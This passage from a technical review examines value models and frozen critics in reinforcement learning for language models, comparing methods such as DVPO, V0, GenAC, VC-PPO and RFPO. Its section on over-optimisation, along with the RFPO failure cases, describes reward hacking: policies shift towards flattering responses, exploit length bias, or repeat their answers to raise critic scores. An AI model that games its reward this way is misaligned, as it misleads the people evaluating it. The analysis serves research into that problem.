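$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q^\mu(s_t,a_t) = r(x,y) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} V^\mu(s_t),$$

which adds the value of every prefix on the way. The table gives both sums for the coin-tossing policy.

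| Response | True reward | Sum of advantages | Sum of action-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| ab | 0 | −0.65 | 0.5 |
| ba | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| bb | 0.7 | 0.05 | 1.5 |

Summed action-values rank ba first because ba passes through the better prefix. In real text, they also favour longer answers. If every prefix has a value of about 0.8, each extra token adds about 0.8 to the total, so a policy could get a large reward by making its answer longer.

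Jia and colleagues prove both results for general decision processes. Their Theorem 7 uses an example with the same structure as the two-token one and rewards of 1, 0, 2/3 and 1/2. The policy that maximises summed action-values gets a reward of 2/3 instead of the maximum of 1. They conclude that using a learned action-value as a reward, a common practice for language models, is "theoretically incorrect". However, they prove only that it can fail, and in many tasks the best response may also have the best prefixes.

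Their Theorem 6 covers learned advantages. If $\varepsilon_A$ is the root-mean-square error of the learned advantages on data from a distribution $\nu$, and the policy is within $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ of the best one for those learned rewards, then its loss in true reward is at most

$$2H\sqrt{C_{\text{sa}}(\nu)}\;\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_{\text{alg}}.$$

The paper defines its error term as a mean squared error but prints it outside the square root. The proof needs it inside, so we put it there. The coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}(\nu)$ covers all possible policies, so for text it grows exponentially with length.

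The factor $H$ is avoidable if one computes the advantages as differences between the outputs of a single value model $\hat V$ instead of training a separate network to predict them. The intermediate values then cancel whether or not they are accurate. This is potential-based shaping again. One adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward at each token, for any function $\Phi$ of the text that is zero once the response has ended. Jia and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell for this method of providing denser rewards while keeping the optimal policy. Advantages are the result of shaping with $\Phi = V^\mu$. Action-values lack the subtraction of $\Phi(s_t)$, which is why their sum can prefer the wrong response.

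If the advantages serve as rewards, the update for a token uses the sum of the advantages from that token onwards, which by the same algebra equals $r(x,y) - V^\mu(s_t)$. This is REINFORCE with a frozen baseline. An error in the baseline, such as one from an out-of-date value, makes the updates noisier but leaves their average correct.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that training is robust to imperfect value models because value estimates act as a baseline and do not change the objective in expectation. This is correct for their experiments, which set $\lambda = 1$ so that every update uses the full return. It does not extend to DVPO, which uses the frozen action-value itself as the advantage. DVPO could avoid the stale-value bias by using its value model's output at the last token as the score and its earlier outputs only as baselines. But each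 token's advantage would then include the randomness of all later tokens, and reducing this noise is the main reason to have a critic.

### Telling the value model which policy it is judging

Another remedy is to give the value model information about the current policy. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this without changing the value model's weights. The model receives 256 earlier prompts and a record of whether the policy answered each one correctly, and it predicts the policy's chance of success on a new prompt. When the policy improves, its record changes, which changes the prediction.

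The model has three parts. A text encoder with 0.6 billion parameters turns each prompt into a list of numbers. A small adapter extracts features related to difficulty. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables, compares the new prompt with the record. Only the adapter is trained. The training data come from about 247 checkpoints of each of three language models, taken during GRPO training on maths problems. The true success rate on each prompt is estimated from ten sampled answers.

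A model with this input can learn that a policy with many past successes will probably succeed again, and ignore the new prompt. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues add a loss that compares two prompts for the same policy, one that it solved and one that it failed. The policy's general ability adds the same amount to both predictions, so it cancels, as the free constant does in a pairwise reward model.

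The table compares V0 with an ordinary value model that keeps training as the policy changes. The ranges cover the three language models. AUC is the probability that a solved prompt gets a higher prediction than a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | V0 | Ordinary value model |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking prompts for one checkpoint, first epoch (AUC) | 0.88–0.89 | 0.64–0.73 |
| Ranking prompts for one checkpoint, all epochs (AUC) | 0.88–0.91 | 0.83–0.90 |
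| Choosing the better of two checkpoints on one prompt | 0.88–0.96 | 0.55–0.68 |
| Mean squared error | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.14 |
| Ranking prompts never seen in training (AUC) | 0.69–0.71 | 0.51–0.56 |

V0's lead is largest at the start of training and in comparisons between checkpoints, where knowledge of the policy matters most. V0 is still better on new prompts, but its AUC falls from about 0.9 to 0.7. Much of its accuracy in the main test therefore seems to come from having seen other checkpoints attempt the same prompts.

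Zhang and colleagues also tested a 72-billion-parameter reward model on bare prompts, and its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.69 across all epochs. This is a harsh test, because a reward model learns to score answers, not prompts. But even a better reward model would give a prompt the same score whichever checkpoint will answer it, so the score can't show which of two checkpoints is more likely to succeed.

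Zhang and colleagues criticise DVPO's use of sampled text because different policies may write similar openings. Their method, V0, instead uses a record of the policy's results, which are a more direct measure of its ability. But producing that record requires scoring the current policy's answers. V0 also predicts values only at the prompt, so it can provide a baseline but can't assign different values to individual tokens. They leave extending the method to individual tokens for future work.

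Shan and colleagues' method, generative actor-critic (GenAC), estimates values within a response by using a language model as the critic. The critic reads a partial solution, reasons about it in text and rates the chance of success as an integer from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the size of the model being trained, a running average of that model's success rate, and an instruction to infer the model's ability from the partial solution.

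There is a theoretical reason for letting the critic reason before it estimates a value. An ordinary critic produces its estimate in one pass through a network of fixed depth, which limits how many computations it can do in sequence. Some value functions are P-complete, and most complexity theorists believe that such a network can't compute them, however wide it is. This argument concerns the hardest cases, but generative critics, which reason first, also did better in an experiment. Ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, fitted to the values of one fixed policy, all had similar errors, and the results varied widely between random seeds. Generative critics had lower errors at every size, and their errors fell as the models grew.

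However, reasoning ability alone was not enough to predict success rates well. GPT-5 did poorly, even though strong language models are often good judges of finished answers. The table gives mean squared errors with and without information about the policy.

| Critic | With information about the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 0.299 | 0.308 |
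| Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, also trained on the policy's results | 0.051 | 0.058 |

Shan and colleagues attribute GPT-5's failure to its lack of information about the policy. Their explanation is supported by the fact that including the two facts in the prompt reduces its error by about a fifth. But the error is still two and a half times that of a much smaller critic trained on the policy's results. The critic may have learned from that training which kinds of problem the policy fails at, or only how to turn a judgement into a well-calibrated probability, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The extra facts make little difference to the trained critic, probably because it has already learned most of what they convey.

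The better estimates also helped to rank next steps. With eight candidates, the generative critic picked the best one 33 per cent of the time and the ordinary critic 20 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. After reinforcement learning on maths problems, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 51.9 per cent for GenAC, 50.4 for PPO with a pretrained ordinary critic, and 50.2 for GRPO. Most of the gain came from two of the benchmarks, and each training iteration used about 2.1 times as much compute as standard PPO.

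Shan and colleagues report that the generative critic's lead grew on unfamiliar problems. Its error was 20 per cent lower than the ordinary critic's on the training distribution, and about 50 per cent lower on competition maths and on science questions. They suggest that this generalisation helps as the policy moves away from its starting point. However, the test changed the problems, so it does not show how accurate the critics remain when the policy changes, which is what makes a frozen value function go out of date. GenAC does not rely on generalisation to keep up with the policy during training, because its critic continues to learn alongside it. V0 keeps its weights fixed but needs a fresh record of the current policy. Both methods therefore depend on new information about that policy.

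### How optimisation finds the reward model's errors

Even a value function that tracks the policy perfectly tracks the reward model's scores, not the true reward. Training then raises the probability of whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy according to the reward model gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$. Differentiating the average error under this policy gives

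$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R - r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\pi(R,\; R - r).$$

If the reward model's errors are unrelated to the true reward, the right-hand side is the variance of the errors. The average overestimate therefore grows whenever the penalty weakens, even if the errors average zero before training. The true reward can still rise for a while, because good responses also become more likely.

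Suppose the reference policy writes three kinds of response. Ordinary responses make up 89 per cent and have a true reward of 0.5, and good ones make up 10 per cent and have a true reward of 0.7. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. The remaining 1 per cent open with flattery and have a true reward of 0.3, but the reward model scores them at 0.8. The table shows the best policy for different penalties.

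| $\beta$ | Share of flattering responses | Reward model's average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 39% | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | 94% | 0.79 | 0.33 |

The reward model's score rises with each row of the table, while the true reward peaks and then falls well below its starting point. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The score alone does not show it, and neither does a critic that predicts the score accurately.

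Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton as evidence that training a policy and critic together can produce a poor policy. That paper, according to its title, is about over-optimisation of reward models. Freezing the critic does not solve over-optimisation, because a value model trained on the same preference labels as a reward model can learn the same mistakes. Shan and colleagues warn that process reward models are "highly susceptible to reward hacking" because they are static evaluators. The same warning applies to DVPO, because its frozen value model is the only training signal besides the KL penalty.

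A frozen value function can, however, slow the policy's progress towards rare overrated responses. In the earlier example, where the reward model overrates one of a prefix's 1,000 completions by 2 points, the data policy's value is only 0.002 too high. If the critic kept learning, this error would grow towards the full 2 points as the policy began to favour that completion. A frozen critic's error stays at 0.002, so the policy has little incentive to choose earlier tokens that lead there. This protection doesn't extend to the last token of a response, where the action-value is the reward model's score itself. Freezing the value function also slows the policy's progress towards rare responses that really are excellent just as much.

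To test the effect of weakening the KL penalty in DVPO, Huang and colleagues trained policies with coefficients of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 and compared them on three chat benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the weakest penalty scored best, with 8.50 against about 7.7 for the other two. On Arena-Hard it scored worst, with 37.5 against 39.2 at 0.05 and 38.6 at 0.10. On AlpacaEval, 0.05 scored best. The results show no consistent sign of over-optimisation over this range. But language models judge these benchmarks, and they may share some of the reward model's preferences, in which case their ratings would understate any over-optimisation.

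## What experiments with pretrained and frozen value models show

The error bounds don't show how large the errors are for real language models, and little research addresses this directly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes off-policy actor-critic training, in which the critic learns from other policies' responses, as "largely unexplored" for language models.

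### Benchmark results for DVPO

Huang and colleagues trained their value models on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several language models answer each prompt and every answer has a numerical score. Their four starting policies had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two were base models that they fine-tuned themselves, using separate parts of the data for fine-tuning, reward or value training, and reinforcement learning. The other two were existing instruction-tuned models. The table gives percentage win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts for which a language model judges the responses. ReMax has no critic and uses the score of the policy's most probable response as its baseline.

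| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.4 | 10.3 | 12.6 | 20.6 |
| PPO | 13.5 | 11.7 | 19.4 | 36.3 |
| GRPO | 13.4 | 10.4 | 21.8 | 34.1 |
| ReMax | 12.2 | 8.9 | 21.9 | 30.8 |
| DPO | – | – | 16.3 | 32.6 |
| DVPO | 15.1 | 11.8 | 24.7 | 39.2 |

DVPO also scored highest on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 for all four models, but some margins were tiny. On the Llama 3 8B base model, it beat PPO by 0.1 points on Arena-Hard, 0.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.03 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. On the instruction-tuned version, its leads on the same benchmarks were 2.9, 7.6 and 0.17. The tables don't report the spread across repeated runs, so the smallest differences could easily be noise.

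These results are good evidence that training with a frozen value model can produce a competitive chat model in several hundred steps, but they do not isolate the effect of freezing. DVPO's value model was trained on numerical scores, while the reward model behind the other methods was trained on pairs. DVPO also uses the action-value itself as the advantage, and all methods shared one set of hyperparameters, which may not suit them equally well. A PPO run that started from the same pretrained value model and kept training it would isolate the effect of freezing, but the paper does not report one.

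With the 8B model on eight A100 GPUs, a PPO step took 70 seconds and 79 GB of memory per GPU, while a DVPO step took 48 seconds and 60 GB. With the 3B model, DVPO cut the time from 23 to 13 seconds and the memory from 41 to 28 GB. Most of the memory saving comes from not training a critic, so GRPO and ReMax, which don't train one either, use nearly as little memory (64 and 61 GB for the 8B model). Pretraining the value model takes about as much compute as training the reward model it replaces.

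### Ranking accuracy and value error

Huang and colleagues compared the frozen value model with PPO's critic from the end of training on held-out pairs of responses. A model gets a pair right if the average value it assigns to the tokens is higher for the preferred response.

| Test data and base model | Frozen value model | PPO's critic |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B | 68.1% | 60.6% |
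| UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3 8B | 63.3% | 57.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Mistral 7B | 60.8% | 53.8% |

The UltraFeedback test favours the frozen model because it trained on responses from the same collection of language models. PPO's critic trained on a single policy's responses to predict that policy's reward. The HH-RLHF prompts were new to both models, and the frozen model still led by 5.8 and 7.0 points. It therefore seems better at predicting which complete responses people prefer.

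Whether the model has learned more about values is a separate question, because values depend on the policy and Huang and colleagues call the model both "policy-conditioned" and "policy-agnostic".

Even an exact value model can do badly on this test. In the two-token example, the exact action-values under the coin-tossing policy average 0.75 for aa, 0.25 for ab, 0.85 for ba and 0.75 for bb. These averages rank four of the six pairs correctly, but wrongly put ba above aa and tie aa with bb. A model that gives 0 to every first token and adds 10 to the reward at the last token would rank all six pairs correctly, even though each of its last-token values is 10 too high.

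For this test, the paper reports accuracy using the mean and six percentiles of the token values. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy ranges from 57 per cent with the 1st percentile to 68 per cent with the mean. The paper does not report accuracy for the last token's action-value, which would be a better choice because it estimates the response's reward under any policy.

Huang and colleagues also compared the value model with an ordinary pairwise reward model trained on the same underlying data. They used RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better of two responses.

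| Category | Llama 3 8B: value model | Llama 3 8B: reward model | Mistral 7B: value model | Mistral 7B: reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 88.3 | 95.5 | 75.4 | 93.8 |
| Chat-Hard | 67.5 | 58.5 | 61.4 | 52.4 |
| Safety | 66.8 | 73.9 | 66.7 | 64.1 |
| Reasoning | 79.2 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 60.3 |

The four-category averages are close, at 75.5 against 73.3 for Llama and 67.0 against 67.7 for Mistral, but individual categories differ by up to 18 points, so the two kinds of training did not produce numerically equivalent models. Huang and colleagues attribute the value model's lead on harder prompts to its token-level learning, but using numerical scores instead of pairs could also explain it.

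### Value models trained on a reward model's scores

Appendix G of the paper comes closest to testing the reward-to-value conversion. It compares two ways of training a value model on the same preference data. The first is a reward-to-value conversion on stored data, in which a reward model scores both responses in each pair and the value model learns from these scores by temporal-difference regression. In the second, the value model learns directly from the +1 and −1 preference labels described earlier.

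On held-out pairs, the converted model was right 64.5 per cent of the time and the directly trained model 67.9 per cent. The base model was apparently Mistral 7B, since the first set of results is identical to those given for that model elsewhere in the paper. The direct model was also ahead on all six percentiles, by 2.6 to 5.5 points, though Huang and colleagues call the outcomes "virtually identical".

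A small loss from going through a reward model is plausible, because a reward model can discard information in the labels. Measuring that loss requires knowing how often the reward model itself ranks the same pairs correctly. The conversion lost almost nothing if that accuracy was 65 per cent, but a lot if it was 75 per cent. The number of pairs also matters, because with 1,000 pairs each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

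The appendix reports only ranking accuracy for the two value models. It does not compare either model's predictions with the average score of a policy's continuations, which the conversion is supposed to estimate. It also does not give benchmark scores for policies trained on each model, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the 3.4-point difference in ranking accuracy affects the trained policies.

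### Starting the critic from the reward model

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, March 2025) provides a more direct test of whether reward-model scores can serve as values. The researchers used ordinary PPO to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve competition maths problems with long chains of reasoning. A program gave +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. When the critic started as a copy of a reward model, as is common in RLHF, the policy's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

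Like the reward models discussed earlier, this one tended to give lower scores to less complete text. When these scores are used as values, they rise along the response, so each new token appears to improve the chance of success. Earlier tokens get more positive advantages because more of this rise comes after them. The paper concludes that this bias led the policy to favour early tokens and stop sooner.

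The proposed remedy, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on responses from a fixed policy, using the final score as the target for every token. PPO then continues to train the critic as usual. VC-PPO also sets $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic, while keeping the common setting of 0.95 for the policy. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the final reward would have a weight of only 0.6 per cent in the critic's target for a token 100 places earlier.

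| Method, with an 8,000-token context | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO without separate values of $\lambda$ | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

Pretraining the critic may not explain the whole rise in AIME score from 5.6 to 29.4 per cent. Another table gives the same 29.4 for a run with $\lambda = 1$ for both critic and policy. If these are the same run, the change in $\lambda$ accounts for part of the rise. The stronger evidence for pretraining is that the bias in the advantages and the collapse in length both disappeared once the critic had learned the starting policy's values.

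After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent with 50 steps of critic pretraining to 30.1 with 100, then fell to 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that overfitting caused the drop. A frozen critic would keep such an error for the whole run, whereas one that continues to train can correct it.

### Pretraining on several policies

VC-PPO's critic starts with the values of one policy. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead pool responses from policies of different strengths. They argue that a critic trained only on the starting policy's responses learns from few long, correct solutions, although the policy will soon write many of them. When the starting policy of a 35-billion-parameter model wrote more than 24,000 tokens, its answer was correct only 5.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent after 1,600 training steps.

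The two runs in the comparison started from the same policy and used the same training recipe but different pretrained critics. After 1,600 steps, the policy trained with the pooled critic averaged 80.78 on seven benchmarks, and the other policy averaged 79.86. But the pooled critic was pretrained on 327,680 responses and the other critic on 65,536. The pooled responses were also longer, so the pooled critic saw nearly ten times as many tokens. The extra data could explain the difference without any benefit from variety. Chance could also explain it, since the paper does not systematically test how much results vary between random seeds.

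The pooled critic also learns an average over several policies, so it should overrate the starting policy's prospects if the others are stronger. Even so, it predicted outcomes better early in reinforcement learning, perhaps because the policy soon came to resemble the stronger ones. The gap then narrowed as both critics learned from the current policy's responses. A frozen critic cannot learn this way, so the choice of pretraining data should matter more for DVPO than it did here.

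On a model with 397 billion parameters, the full method averaged 87.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 85.1 for a modern version of GRPO. Each step took 27 to 40 per cent longer than with GRPO across the models tested. The higher average supports using a good critic, but it is not evidence for freezing the critic.

### A frozen critic as the only reward

Reward-free policy optimization (RFPO), the method in *Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026), relies on a frozen critic even more heavily than DVPO does. The critic came from an ordinary PPO run that trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems, with a program checking the answers. It was trained on 563,200 labelled responses over 800 steps. The researchers then froze it and restarted training from the policy at step 700, so the critic had already been trained on responses from slightly later policies than the one it would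 evaluate.

RFPO uses the critic's value at the last token as the reward. It uses the values at earlier tokens only as baselines, which avoids the main problem with out-of-date values. The exception is the roughly 27 per cent of training responses that reached the length limit, where the last value is a forecast of how the response would have ended and can still go out of date.

The critic was good at telling correct from incorrect responses. A version from step 200 had an AUC of 0.91 on responses from an early policy. The final version reached 0.94 on the same responses and 0.96 on those of a later policy. Part of this performance comes from recognising easy problems. Among attempts at the same problem, the final critic's AUC was 0.84, while preferring shorter responses gave 0.58.

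At 256 tokens, the AUC was 0.96 across all problems but only 0.53 among attempts at the same problem, which is close to guessing. By 4,096 tokens, the within-problem AUC had risen to 0.84. Two attempts may still have almost equal chances of success after a few sentences, so the low early figure doesn't necessarily mean the critic is inaccurate.

Before training, the researchers calibrated the critic on 512 responses. Among equally correct answers it gave lower scores to longer ones, so they subtracted a correction for length, $b(\ell)$. The reward is then

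$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat V - b(\ell) > 0.5215, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This rule agreed with the answer-checking program on 93.4 per cent of the calibration responses. After 300 steps, the RFPO policy averaged 41.1 per cent on four test sets, compared with 41.8 for PPO with correct labels and 40.0 for the starting policy. The paper describes RFPO as matching PPO, but PPO gained only 1.8 points, so a difference between the two would be hard to detect. On one test set, AMC 2023, the RFPO policy scored below the starting policy (70.0 against 71.4).

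Several variants failed:

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected score as the reward | Responses shortened by 73 per cent within 100 steps, and validation accuracy fell by 17 points |
| Length correction but no threshold | Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 21.2 to 29.2 per cent, then fell to 16.2 |
| Critic's score as the reward, with a limit of 1,024 tokens in training | Training accuracy rose from 5.5 to 19.3 per cent, while validation accuracy fell from 49.1 to 39.1 |

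The first failure is clearly over-optimisation. The average score exceeded the true success rate by 0.19 at the start and by 0.70 at the end. In the second, the policy exploited the remaining dependence on length, and by the end it stated its answer about 68 times per response. The threshold prevents this because a higher score adds no reward once a response has passed it. In the third, fewer than 1 per cent of responses finished within the limit, so the critic was scoring text unlike anything in its training data.

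The successful runs show why a stable ranking is not enough. The critic's AUC had no significant trend as the policy changed, but the share of responses it rewarded exceeded the share that were correct by at most 1 percentage point at first and by about 5 points later. The critic's values also shifted during its own training. Between steps 200 and 300, its average AUC rose slightly, from 0.923 to 0.930, while the best threshold moved from 0.46 to 1.08. The later version ranked responses slightly better, but many of its values were impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

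Freezing the critic reduced the compute for a 300-step run from 388 to 281 GPU-hours. Training the critic had taken 939 GPU-hours, so about nine such runs would be needed to save as much compute as the training used. That number would be lower if one also counted the starting policy, which the same training produced, as a benefit.

### Which terms in the bounds have measurements

| Quantity | Closest measurement | What is missing |
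|---|---|---|
| Reward error, $\varepsilon_R$ | Ranking accuracy for DVPO; agreement with a checker for RFPO | The largest error, and the error on later policies' responses for DVPO |
| Solver residual, $\delta$ | Training losses | The residual at individual tokens |
| Coverage, $C$ | None | Response probabilities under both policies |
| Value error, $\varepsilon_Q$ | Shen and colleagues' critic against new responses, for whole prompts | Errors at later prefixes as the policy moves away from a frozen critic |

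RFPO comes closest to measuring the reward error, because the checker supplies the true reward. Disagreement on 6.6 per cent of responses corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.26, so the bound $\sqrt{C}\,\bar\varepsilon_R$ stays below 1 only if $C$ is below about 15. Training with RFPO was stable for 300 steps, but $C$ was not measured, so it is unclear whether the policy stayed within that range or the critic generalised beyond it.

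The natural way to measure value error is to compare a model's predictions with the average result of new continuations. Shen and colleagues plotted their critic's value for each prompt against such averages and found that they rose together. The studies of V0 and generative critics also compared predictions with sampled success rates (see the previous section). VinePPO's sampling procedure (ICML 2025) can check a critic in the same way at any prefix. For DVPO, this check would show whether the frozen values remain accurate during training, which ranking accuracy cannot show.

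### An experiment that would measure them together

A direct test needs a task with a known true reward $r$, such as maths problems with a program that checks answers. It also needs a data policy $\mu$ whose token probabilities the researchers can compute. The UltraFeedback responses are unsuitable because they come from many different models. The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. Collect responses from $\mu$, train a reward model $R$ on comparisons between them, and freeze it.
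2. Convert $R$ into a value model $\hat V$ on the stored responses, and freeze that too.
3. Train a policy against $\hat V$ and save about ten versions of it along the way.
4. For each saved policy $\pi$, take prefixes from its responses. Continue every prefix several times with $\pi$ and several times with $\mu$, and score all the results with both $R$ and $r$.

These scores separate the value error into three parts:

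$$\hat V - V^\pi = \big(\hat V - V_R^\mu\big) + \big(V_R^\mu - V_R^\pi\big) + \big(V_R^\pi - V^\pi\big).$$

The first part of the error comes from the solver, the second from the change in policy, and the third from the reward model. Comparing $R$ with $r$ on complete responses measures the reward error directly, both on the stored data and on each policy's own responses.

Random variation between continuations would inflate a simple estimate of the squared error. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the scores of two independent continuations of the same prefix, this problem disappears, because

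$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V - G_1)(\hat V - G_2)\big] = \big(\hat V - V\big)^2.$$

If rewards are 0 or 1, sampling eight continuations from each of 1,000 prefixes would estimate an accurate model's mean squared error with a standard error of at most about 0.0015, which is precise enough to detect a typical value error of 0.1. Covering ten saved policies would require 160,000 continuations, about half the number of responses that one 300-step RFPO run generates.

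One can measure the solver's residual at a prefix by comparing $\hat V$ there with its average over the next tokens, weighted by their probabilities under $\mu$. The few dozen most likely tokens usually account for almost all of this average. Coverage is harder to measure. One can estimate the average ratio $C_2$ from the probabilities of sampled complete responses under $\pi$ and $\mu$, but the sample can miss rare responses with very large ratios. It gives only a lower bound on the largest ratio, $C$.

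The experiment should also include three other training runs with the same data and several random seeds. One would use a frozen value model trained directly on the comparisons. Another would start with the converted value model and keep training it with $R$. The third would replace the critic with the average $R$ score of new continuations. If the directly trained model produces a better policy than the converted one, the conversion loses something useful. If the critic that keeps training produces a better policy than both frozen models, the frozen values are out of date. If even the run with new continuations raises the score from $R$ while the true reward falls, the problem is the reward model, and a better value function would not solve it.
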